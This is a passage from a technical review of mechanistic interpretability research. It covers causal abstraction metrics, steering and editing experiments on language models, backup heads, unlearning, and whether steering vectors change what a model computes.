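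Linearity may also be the wrong property to restrict. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked which changes of coordinates keep each concept in its own block. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each 0 or 1 and each hold one concept. We can re-express them as $Y_1$, which is 1 when $X_1$ and $X_2$ differ, and $Y_2 = X_2$. This loses no information, and if we re-express the interventions in the same way, every causal prediction still holds and the match is still exact. But the first concept no longer has its own location. It now depends on both coordinates, so setting it to 0 means copying $Y_2$ into $Y_1$ instead of writing a fixed value.

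Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change preserves every abstraction built on a given set of blocks if and only if it makes an invertible change within each block and then rearranges the coordinates while keeping track of which block each came from. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may leave a particular one intact. The changes within a block can be non-linear, but even a linear change, such as a rotation, is excluded if it mixes two blocks. The threat to a location therefore comes from mixing blocks. The result is of limited use for finding a location because it assumes that researchers have already chosen the blocks, and an alignment map is meant to make that choice.

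### Testing on new inputs and on random networks

Requiring the map to work on unseen inputs seems a more direct way to rule out a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues grant that their theorem guarantees nothing about such inputs, and they describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. But the high scores in their main experiments already came from swaps not used in training. The test sentences were also new, although the names in them had appeared in training.

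When the researchers used entirely different names for training and testing, even the non-linear map no longer worked in the largest Pythia model with random weights. In the trained model, the non-linear map still gave a perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high. Holding out names separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which holding out sentences had failed to do. Researchers could test a "defer" switch the same way, by fitting the map on geography questions and testing it on chemistry, or by fitting it on "I believe" and testing it on "Are you sure?".

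This is the best reply so far, but the evidence comes from one task in one layer of one model. The reply also doesn't directly address location. Sutter and colleagues didn't report whether testing on new names restores the differences between layers, or between rival algorithms, that disappeared under non-linear maps. A trained model could pass the test at many layers because they all carry the necessary information in a form that generalizes.

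Random networks can serve as a baseline too. If a map scores as well on a random network as on the trained one, its score is no evidence that the trained network learned the causal model. This check correctly rules out the 100% scores in the names task as evidence of learning. But the difference between the two scores doesn't measure what training added, since the two smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, these models' activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the necessary information harder to extract. Random weights preserve a lot of information about the input, so a random network is a demanding baseline for some models, though it may be an easy one for others.

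### Which maps can support an explanation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that if running a program requires only some mapping from an object's physical states to the program's states, then almost any object runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its maps respect causal relations and still match every suitable network to every algorithm.

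One response largely accepts that any network can be matched to any model. On this view, a system implements a computation relative to a class of permitted maps, and that class can include every invertible map. From such a map, we can work out how to manipulate the system and what would happen if we did, which is all that a minimal interventionist account of explanation requires. But proponents of this view argue that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much.

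Their example is a circuit that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" exactly when both pairs match or neither does. It first computes whether the left pair matches, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never computes whether the right pair matches, although the left comparison and the final answer together determine this. Under a suitable map, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that makes both comparisons. But to change the left comparison while leaving the right one alone, we would have to rewrite the rule that produces the final answer, not just overwrite a value.

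Geiger and colleagues think we hesitate to say that this circuit "really" makes both comparisons because we want explanations to predict new cases. Suppose a child can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child has learned to compare each pair and then compare the results, we would expect the same method to work with arrows. That prediction is reliable only if the child's mind treats arrows as new inputs to the same process. A contrived map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), who found that linear localization of causal variables helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

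Another reply to this objection is that contrived maps are hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true for the causal model that stores the first object's identity, but the same kind of network learned nearly perfect maps for the other two causal models, for both algorithms in the three-pair task, and for language models with random weights. Researchers therefore can't rely on training difficulty to rule out bad maps.

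The emphasis on prediction is more convincing, and it fits the result with new names. It also means that saying "this layer implements a defer switch" doesn't by itself locate the switch, since in the minimal sense the statement is true of nearly every layer. A researcher would have to make a stronger claim, for example that a switch found at layer 14 predicts when the model will defer on other topics, in other languages or after more training. Even then, layers 14 and 25 might predict equally well, and the account gives no reason to prefer one. Geiger and colleagues don't offer a general rule for choosing maps, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks.

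### Testing the parts that should not matter

Some proposals from 2026 keep the causal model and make the scoring stricter. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out that IIA checks only the output, so it can miss errors in the variables along the way. It also takes for granted that the activations outside the alignment are irrelevant. Their causal abstraction error (CAE) addresses both problems. In the notation of the previous section, and for a deterministic network,

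$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[D\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}(Y),\ \tau_Y(\mathcal{L}_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the causal model, and $Y$ is the set of high-level variables to score. The map $\tau_Y$ translates the network's state into values of $Y$, and $D$ measures how far these are from the predicted values. CAE is the average of $D$ over many interventions, often on several variables at once, so a perfect match scores 0.

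The most important change is that some interventions also overwrite the remainder, $\Pi_\bot$, with random values. The causal model has no variable for the remainder, so its prediction stays the same. If the network's result changes, the remainder wasn't inert and the error goes up.

Méloux and colleagues compared CAE with more than 30 other measures on simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a gene network, a computer chip and a small transformer whose weights came from a compiler. They also built six pairs of valid and invalid explanations whose differences are hard to detect. CAE distinguished the valid explanation from the invalid one in all six pairs, while IIA did so in only two. Without the interventions on the remainder, CAE failed on two of the six.

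The number of interventions needed to reject a false causal model depends mainly on how rare its errors are. In one experiment, a false causal model of the compiled transformer predicted wrongly on one input in $\ell$, where $\ell$ is the input length. Detecting this with 95% probability took roughly $2.5\ell$ interventions, regardless of the transformer's size. At that rate, a causal model of deference that fails on 1% of prompts would take about 250 interventions to reject.

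The test on the remainder would be hard to apply to a language model in this form. The remainder contains the question, the grammar and everything else needed to produce an answer, so replacing it with noise would ruin the answer even if the proposed switch were real. A fairer version might replace the remainder with its value from another prompt that has the same question and claim in different words. Noise can also cause false alarms in simpler systems. In one of the six pairs, overwriting the remainder raised the error of the valid explanation and made it harder to distinguish from the invalid one.

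CAE doesn't solve the problem raised by the theorem either, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. They wrote the maps for their benchmark by hand, so the results show that CAE can detect a false causal model when the map is reasonable, but not whether it would detect a bad map trained to score well.

### Confidence that survives adaptive testing

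Even with a suitable map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an estimate from a sample of swaps. Researchers often watch the score as they add swaps, stop when it looks good, or search for failures and add more swaps like them. Ordinary confidence intervals may not be valid when they do any of these things. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes intervals that remain valid in these cases.

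The method, certified interventional fidelity (CIF), first requires researchers to state what they are estimating:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\ i \sim Q}[z(x, i)]$$

Here $z$ is a score between 0 and 1 for input $x$ and intervention $i$, such as whether the network and the causal model agree. $P$ and $Q$ are the chosen distributions of inputs and interventions. If researchers fix the number of tests $n$ in advance, the true average lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the observed average with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this margin is 4.3 percentage points.

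To allow for repeated checking, CIF divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. It replaces $\delta$ with $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, which sums to $\delta$ over all $n$. After 1,000 swaps the margin is now 9.5 points, but researchers can check after every swap and stop whenever they like.

Researchers who want to concentrate on likely failures can draw some interventions from a second distribution $R$, making the overall distribution $q = (1 - \alpha)Q + \alpha R$. They then multiply the score of each intervention $i$ by $Q(i)/q(i)$, which gives less weight to the interventions they oversampled. The weighted average still estimates $\theta$, and no weight can exceed $1/(1 - \alpha)$.

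A third technique gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate value $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true average isn't $m$:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(z_t - m)\big)$$

The gambler sets each stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the score $z_t$. If $m$ is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. CIF therefore rejects every $m$ for which the money reaches 20 units.

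Asiaee tested CIF on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The "causal models" were simplified networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, so they were smaller but not necessarily easier to understand. The table shows how often each simplified network gave the same answer as the original when every unit had a 50% or a 10% chance of being swapped. The last two columns give the number of tests needed to certify at least 90% agreement at the 10% swap rate.

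| How the simplified network was made | Agreement, 50% swapped | Agreement, 10% swapped | Tests needed, simple intervals | Tests needed, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 69% | 99% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units with learned formulas | 56% | 98% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keep random units | 52% | 95% | 3,549 | 249 |

Betting made certification 13 to 18 times more efficient here, but for localization, the difference between the two swap rates matters more. The same simplified network can look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on how severe the interventions are, so a reported IIA means little unless researchers also state how they chose the swaps. Concentrating on likely failures was more useful for finding them than for certification, where it gave no speedup and roughly doubled the number of tests for the best network.

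In simulations with repeated checking and adaptive sampling, the simple intervals always contained the true value, while the betting intervals contained it in 93% to 100% of runs. The lowest figure would fall slightly short of the 95% level used in the other experiments.

Asiaee also applied CIF to attention heads in GPT-2 Small that previous work had linked to choosing between two names. Restoring 3 of these heads in a corrupted run recovered 96.4% of the normal preference for the right name, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. The betting method certified at least 90% recovery after 110 tests for the smaller set and 102 for the larger. Both figures are reliable, but they don't determine whether the behavior is located in the 3 heads or the 13.

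Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity accurately from knowing that it is the right quantity to estimate. Someone who applied CIF to the random Pythia models, using the names on which the map was trained, would quickly certify an IIA close to 100%.

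## Whether successful edits single out one location

A successful edit supports the claim that a behavior is located at the edited site only if edits at other sites do worse in a fair comparison. Researchers can also test the reverse inference by first locating a behavior and then checking whether an edit at that site changes it. Both inferences have failed in careful experiments.

### Truthfulness in 16 of 1,024 heads

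Inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method that Kenneth Li and others introduced in 2023, aims to make a model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated it on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and paired each question with true and false answers. For each head, they trained a probe to tell from the head's output whether the answer was true, and they kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. To steer the model, they added a vector to each selected head's output at every generated token. The vector pointed from the head's mean output for false answers to its mean output for true ones.

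They scored models by multiplying average truthfulness by average informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by giving noncommittal answers. As a control, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads and built vectors for them in the same way. Steering the heads chosen by probing worked much better than steering random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which often had no noticeable effect. Li and others had also found that steering every head made the model no more truthful than steering the chosen 16. The choice of site seemed to matter, as it had with the music models discussed earlier.

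But this comparison is biased against the random heads, because the same data were used to choose the heads and compute the vectors. If a probe does badly on a head, the difference between that head's average outputs is also likely to be noisy. An edit to a random head may therefore fail because its vector was poor, even if a better vector would have worked there.

### Finding the best edit at a site

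Wang and Veitch made the comparison fairer by training the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They arranged the data in triples, each with a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. Let $\pi_0$ give the original model's probabilities and $\pi_\phi$ the edited model's. The training method, identity preference optimization (IPO), adjusts the edit to bring the following quantity close to a target of $1/(2\tau)$:

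$$\log\left(\frac{\pi_\phi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} \Big/ \frac{\pi_\phi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This measures how far the edit has raised the odds of the true answer relative to the false one. The researchers choose the target $\tau$, and when it is finite, training does not reward raising the odds further once the true answer is far enough ahead.

The edit itself resembles steering. Let $o^l$ be the combined output of all the heads in layer $l$, and let $W^l$ be the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream $r$. The edit is

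$$r^{l+1} \leftarrow r^{l+1} + \langle a^l, o^l \rangle\, W^l b^l$$

The vector $b^l$ acts as the steering vector, and $a^l$ sets its strength based on what the heads computed on each input. Both are learned during training. Wang and Veitch confined the edit to certain heads by fixing the entries of $b^l$ for all other heads at zero.

Without that restriction, the edited model was almost ideally truthful and informative, far better than with ITI. An edit confined to the 16 probed heads did about as well, but trained edits often did just as well at the random sets of heads that had performed so poorly under ITI. The successful edit at the probed heads therefore does not by itself show that truthfulness is located there.

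An edit to sixteen heads might have too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits to 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of these edits matched the results of tuning the whole model, and no probe was accurate at any of those five heads. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the model's heads could each control truthfulness alone, though the plausible range from a sample of 24 is 70 to 430.

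The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of a single head matters. The 16 probed heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities the model gives fixed answers rather than on what it writes. These heads may be connected to how the model ranks answers, though Wang and Veitch caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of a location either.

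### Whether a trained edit builds a new route

The best reply is that training may create a new mechanism for the behavior instead of using the model's existing one. The experiment would then show what a head can be made to do rather than what it normally does. Staniszewski and colleagues gave a similar explanation when a trained edit to their music models did worse in the layers they had identified.

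The form of the edit makes this reply more plausible. Wang and Veitch restricted $b^l$, which determines where the edit writes, but not $a^l$, which reads from every head in the layer. A "single-head" edit can therefore collect information from 32 heads and write the result through one of them, even if that head carried no information about truth before the edit.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that truthfulness has no location in the model, because the model's own computation could still depend on the 16 probed heads even if training can build another route elsewhere. But it doesn't justify the original inference. If training can build a new route at almost any set of heads, successful training at the probed heads isn't evidence for a location either. ITI doesn't train its vectors this way, but its comparison with random heads was unfair.

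The experiment also doesn't determine the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS), because the trained edit writes new values into the heads, and Wang and Veitch didn't ablate the heads. They did rule out a unique location for control, since editing any one of at least five heads, or any of many sets of 16, can make this model truthful. Someone who monitored only the probed heads could miss a change made through other heads.

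### From a stored fact to an edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps someone change it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer produced the answer. They then restored the ordinary outputs of five neighboring MLP layers at one token and measured how much of the answer's probability recovered.

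The edits used ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. Each edit's score was the increase in the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, even though tracing often placed the fact elsewhere. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

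When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for location to explain, so Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more unexplained than before, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggested that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. If so, an edit at one layer can override what the model has accumulated at others.

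Like other denoising methods, causal tracing is closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity. A layer can be sufficient to restore a fact without being an especially good place to rewrite it, and edits can work very well at layers that have little effect in the tracing test.

How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this in two models that fill in missing words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that scored highest in tracing were also the best to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing picked out. These correlations are across layers, whereas the −0.13 is across facts at one layer, so the results don't conflict. But researchers can't tell in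 advance whether a new model will behave like LLaDA or Dream.

### Sign errors in five models

The studies of facts edited weights, but Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, asked the same question about activations. They studied an error that depends on a single token, in which a model works through a long calculation, writes one wrong plus or minus sign, and does the rest correctly. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B gave 323 as the determinant of a matrix when the right answer was 83. The researchers collected such errors from five models on two tasks, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integration by parts. They fixed their predictions and pass marks before looking at the held-out cases, and confirmed 23 of the 29 predictions they scored.

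To locate the decision, they replayed each solution up to the sign and converted the residual stream at every layer into scores for the two signs, as if that layer were the last. In all five models, the preference for the sign the model wrote usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Correct signs showed the same pattern, except for Gemma's on determinants. These layers are therefore where the models write signs in general, not specifically where they make errors. The location is also coarse, since it includes the network's final layers.

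The researchers then computed a sign direction $\hat{d}$ from the model's output weights for the minus and plus tokens. They subtracted it from the output $h$ of two late layers:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the layer's contribution along the direction. At $\alpha = 3$ it replaces that contribution with one twice as large in the opposite direction. The table shows the results at $\alpha = 3$ for held-out errors in which the model wrote a minus. The first column of figures covers all determinant errors in which the model clearly preferred the sign it wrote.

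| Model | Determinant errors that peaked late | Signs flipped, determinants | Signs flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 17 of 41 | 15 of 28 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 39 of 114 | 39 of 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42 of 121 | 13 of 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 5 of 122 | 3 of 68 |

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs in the whole experiment, so the effects depend on the direction. Phi-4 was by far the hardest model to steer, even though its errors peaked late most consistently.

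The edit that succeeded in Llama turns minus signs into plus signs whether they are right or wrong. On determinants, it broke 131 of the 138 correct answers in which Llama had written a minus, and none of the 72 in which it had written a plus. The edit therefore gives control over the sign but does not separate errors from correct work.

Most of that control also came from pushing the layers' contribution past zero. On determinants, the written sign was ahead in 163 of Llama's held-out errors. Setting the two layers' contribution to exactly zero flipped 14 of them, while the edit at $\alpha = 3$ flipped 71. On integration by parts, removing the contribution of five late layers together lowered the wrong sign's average lead from 14.6 logits to 7.5, whereas removing random sets of five layers lowered it by only 0.3 on average. The five late layers clearly help to write the sign, but removing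 their contribution flipped just 1 of 21 errors, which implies a PN of about 0.05.

A rough test of sufficiency gave an even lower figure. The researchers took a late layer's average output in runs with errors and copied it into runs in which Llama had written the correct sign. This reduced the correct sign's lead by as much as 3.1 logits on determinants and 7.6 on integration, but it made none of the 130 correct determinant answers or 47 correct integration answers wrong. The average mixes errors of both signs, so copying from more closely matched runs might have had a larger effect. Still, an edit controlled the outcome in 13 of 14 cases in Llama, even though simpler tests at similar layers gave low values for both PN and PS.

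### Why Phi-4 resists

Agarwal and colleagues offer two explanations for the Phi-4 result. The first is its large margin on determinants, where the wrong sign typically led by 17.8 logits, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for most of the other models. The edit at $\alpha = 3$ cut this lead to a little under 60% of its original size, which was rarely enough to flip the sign. The second is redundancy, since about 15 late MLP layers pushed toward the written sign and the two that the researchers steered supplied only 19% of the MLPs' total push.

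Much stronger edits did flip some errors. Steering one layer at $\alpha = 12$ flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and adjusting the strength to each error's measured response flipped 5 of 10. The direction therefore has some causal influence in Phi-4, but a fixed strength that works in other models is too weak to overcome Phi-4's margins.

The evidence for the location is weaker. Ablating all 15 credited layers together lowered the wrong sign's lead by only 1.3 logits on average, so redundancy among those layers can't be the whole explanation. Something else must either already supply the sign or take over when those layers are ablated. In a separate test on held-out determinants, removing the sign direction from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.7 logits, compared with 0.2 for the five layers the researchers had identified.

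Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Phi-4's circuit is correctly located but hard to steer. Another reading is that its location was never confirmed causally, because it was inferred from what each layer seems to push toward, not from what happens without that layer. On either reading, a late peak in the sign's lead didn't predict which models would respond. The peak also gives no estimate of PN, which is close to zero in Phi-4 even for 15 layers at once.

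### Backups and counterweights

*The Hydra Effect* found that a model can compensate for the loss of important components even if it was trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so it would be an obvious explanation for why a network develops backups.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports ablations of GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three attention heads help supply the correct name, which normally leads the other by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This resembles the OR circuit described earlier.

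Finding such backups is difficult because a fully dormant one can look exactly like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on the intact model, including the effect of ablating each head alone, can always tell the two apart. Their method ablates each candidate head $u$ twice, once with the known set of heads $S$ present and once with $S$ removed:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

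Here $\delta z$ is the change in the model's logits when $u$ is ablated, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of that change. A backup gets a high score because ablating it changes the logits much more once $S$ is gone. An irrelevant head scores about zero. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. It needs two ablations per head instead of a test of every combination, but researchers must already know the first set of heads.

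Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether the compensating parts were ever dormant. Instead of simply deleting a signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes it, and −1 gives it the value it has on a matching prompt with the opposite answer. They asked four models to judge statements true or false. Most of the later components they examined followed a straight line:

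$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the right answer, and $\gamma_r$ is its response to the signal. Of 81 components, 68 had a clear response, which was negative for 52. These 52 act as counterweights that oppose the signal in the ordinary run, so when researchers remove the signal, the opposition disappears too. Nothing new has switched on, even though the model appears to have repaired itself. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

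Both mechanisms can operate in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing copied words gradually stopped doing so.

A backup is a second location because it can help produce the behavior by another route, while a counterweight may only have been reducing the first site's effect. Either one makes ablation understate what a site normally contributes. For example, if a site adds 4 logits to the wrong answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1.5, ablating the site lowers the wrong answer's lead by only 2.5. When a site has a low PN but a high PS, researchers should therefore repeat the ablation with other candidate sites removed.

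### Locating a behavior in order to remove it

Adding a behavior requires editing only one site that works, and there may be hundreds of such sites. Removing a behavior is harder because the edit has to block every route that could produce it. The relevant measure for removal is therefore the probability of necessity (PN) of the whole set of edited sites, measured while activations in the rest of the network are allowed to change in response.

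Unlearning means trying to remove knowledge from a trained model. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined methods that change only the weights thought to hold the unwanted knowledge. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, changing randomly selected regions worked equally well. This doesn't necessarily show that location is irrelevant here too, because a model may stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it, and tests of its output can't always detect whether that information remains.

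In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with models in which they had chosen where information was stored. They trained the models on the personal details of invented people, allowing each group of profiles to change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used several unlearning methods to remove half of the groups and scored how well each method's changes identified the weights storing those groups, with 0.5 being chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method that had been told the right weights scored 0.915. The existing method nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as the simple one.

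The difference became clearer when the researchers briefly trained the edited models on other people's details and then asked again for the deleted email addresses. Models edited with the method that was given the right weights leaked the fewest. For phone and license numbers, that method resisted leaks no better than the best existing one. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store knowledge in such well-defined places. Their results still suggest that location can matter for removal even when it makes little difference to the model's answers right after the edit. Someone who edits a "defer" site should therefore check whether deference returns after further training on unrelated material.

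Removing unwanted knowledge may damage useful knowledge even when the location is complete and correct. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats locating unwanted knowledge and its overlap with useful knowledge as separate problems. With the same data and three unlearning algorithms, models that kept the two kinds of knowledge more distinct consistently lost less of the useful kind. Llama's sign direction shows a similar overlap, since the edit that corrected its wrong minus signs also destroyed nearly all of the correct ones.

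## Whether edits write values that the model itself uses

An edit that reliably makes a model defer to the user may work by setting a value that later layers normally use, or by pushing the output toward the user's answer through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Both kinds of edit control the behavior, but only the first shows where the model's deference normally comes from.

### A stored value that later steps use

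Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) drew this distinction in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using a task where the right next step is always known. A language model reads a starting state and a list of moves, then writes the state after each move. The state has a visible part with four possible values, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups that define their moves. In D8, for example, making a certain move twice restores the starting state, while in Q8 it restores the visible part but flips the hidden bit.

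The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write these running states. They then edited the residual stream at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. Let $s$ be the current state and $\tilde{s}$ the state with the same visible part and the opposite hidden bit. The edit at layer 12 was

$$h \leftarrow h + P\big(\mu(\tilde{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for a state and $P$ projects onto a subspace of 16 dimensions. The printed token stayed the same, so the text still showed the original bit. If later layers read the edited value, the model should apply the next move to $\tilde{s}$ instead of $s$.

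After the 16-dimensional edit, the next hidden bit matched the edited state on 80% of prompts in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions outside the chosen subspace, produced a match on about 2% of prompts. Replacing the whole activation at the edited token worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit.

The edit might have supplied the next answer directly rather than a state, and these figures alone can't rule that out. Shih and colleagues therefore kept the edited state fixed and changed the upcoming move to one that leads to a different bit. The model's answer changed with the move, whereas an answer supplied directly by the edit would have stayed the same. The share of answers that fit the actual move exceeded the share that fit the alternative by 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8.

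As another control, the researchers tested whether the model was copying a continuation carried over with the edit. They took the activation from a real run that had reached $\tilde{s}$ but continued to a different next bit. In Q8, the model followed the current move on 80% of prompts and the other run's continuation on 20%. In D8, the figures were 90% and 10%.

These controls are limited because the hidden value is a single bit. In both groups, flipping that bit always flips the next one, whichever move follows, so an edit that made the model reverse its result would also pass. Testing a stored value with more than two settings would distinguish such an edit from one that changes the value the model uses.

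The model's training mattered more than whether the bit was readable. A probe could read the current bit perfectly in both the original Qwen model and a version fine-tuned only on final answers, because the bit was the printed token, but the edit had only a chance-level effect on the next bit in both models. Training on the running states turned the readable token into a value that the model computes with. The result also held in Mistral-7B, where agreement was 0.93 for Q8 and 0.94 for D8.

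In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. When the models wrote the states themselves, agreement on the next bit was 0.90 in D8 and 0.66 in Q8. The Q8 result was below the pass mark of 0.70 the researchers had set in advance. The final answer still followed the edited state on 85% of prompts in D8 and 72% in Q8. These figures cover only runs in which the model had made no mistake before the edit, 77% of runs in D8 and 46% in Q8.

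### A compact value with a concentrated or spread-out route

The stored value, which Shih and colleagues call the register, took up very few of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions. The edit reached full strength with one direction in Q8 and two in D8. In D8, the direction along which the activations differed most failed by itself, so a researcher who tested only that direction would have missed the register.

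The routes from the register to the next answer differed much more. The researchers ablated 38 candidate components one at a time, mostly attention connections that carry information from one token to another. In Q8, removing one connection in layer 22 eliminated 94% of the model's preference for the edited state over the original, and restoring it brought the preference back. In D8, the same connection accounted for only 24%, and no other candidate accounted for more.

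A set of four connections in D8, spread over layers 19 to 25, accounted for 68.7% on average across ten samples of prompts. The set was selected partly using two of those samples, but the average over the other eight was almost the same. A typical random set of four connections had about a tenth of the effect. The combined effect of the four was larger than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they are partly redundant.

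Locating where a model stores a value is different from locating where it uses the value. For example, a single direction could hold a "defer" switch that many later components read. Editing the switch would then control whether the model defers, but blocking any one of those components would not.

With the Q8 connection ablated, the model still wrote the correct next bit on 82% of unedited prompts in one sample and 79% in another. The researchers count this as preserved behavior, but it also suggests that the model can get the right bit another way when the stored value is unedited, perhaps by reading the printed token through other layers. The connection is therefore much less necessary for the model's ordinary answers than for the edit's effect, most of which depends on it.

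### Steering vectors at their natural size

Shih and colleagues next asked whether ordinary steering writes to such a register. They tested function vectors, which are steering vectors built by averaging the outputs of a few influential attention heads. In Q8, a function vector produced the intended next bit on 64% of new prompts, not far below the 80% for the register edit. But its change was 2.19 times as large and pointed in a rather different direction (median cosine 0.25), with only 6% to 13% of its squared length in the register's subspace. The vector therefore didn't write a register value directly, though later layers might still convert its change into one.

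Most behaviors have no known register to compare with, so the researchers turned to a test that doesn't need one. They gave models ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. In the correct prompt, each example had the right answer, and in the shuffled prompt the same answers appeared in the wrong places. The tasks were changing verbs from present to past in Qwen 2.5 7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. If a steering vector recreates what the model naturally computes on a correct prompt, two predictions follow:

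- Copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled run, at the same layer and token, should also work.
- The vector should still work when researchers shrink it to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts.

Neither prediction held. The steering vector that worked in Qwen had a length of 210.8, 77 times the median natural difference of 2.74. In Llama, the lengths were 20.22 and 0.78, a ratio of 26. The table shows how much each edit raised the right answer's lead over a wrong one, on a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means as much improvement as copying in the last token's activations from the correct prompt after every remaining layer.

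| Edit at a single layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

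The lower rows show that specificity and naturalness are different properties. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked, a result that would pass most controls in steering research, but that vector did almost nothing at natural size. In Qwen, a vector for the wrong task worked slightly better than the right one, so much of the effect there came from a large push in any of several structured directions.

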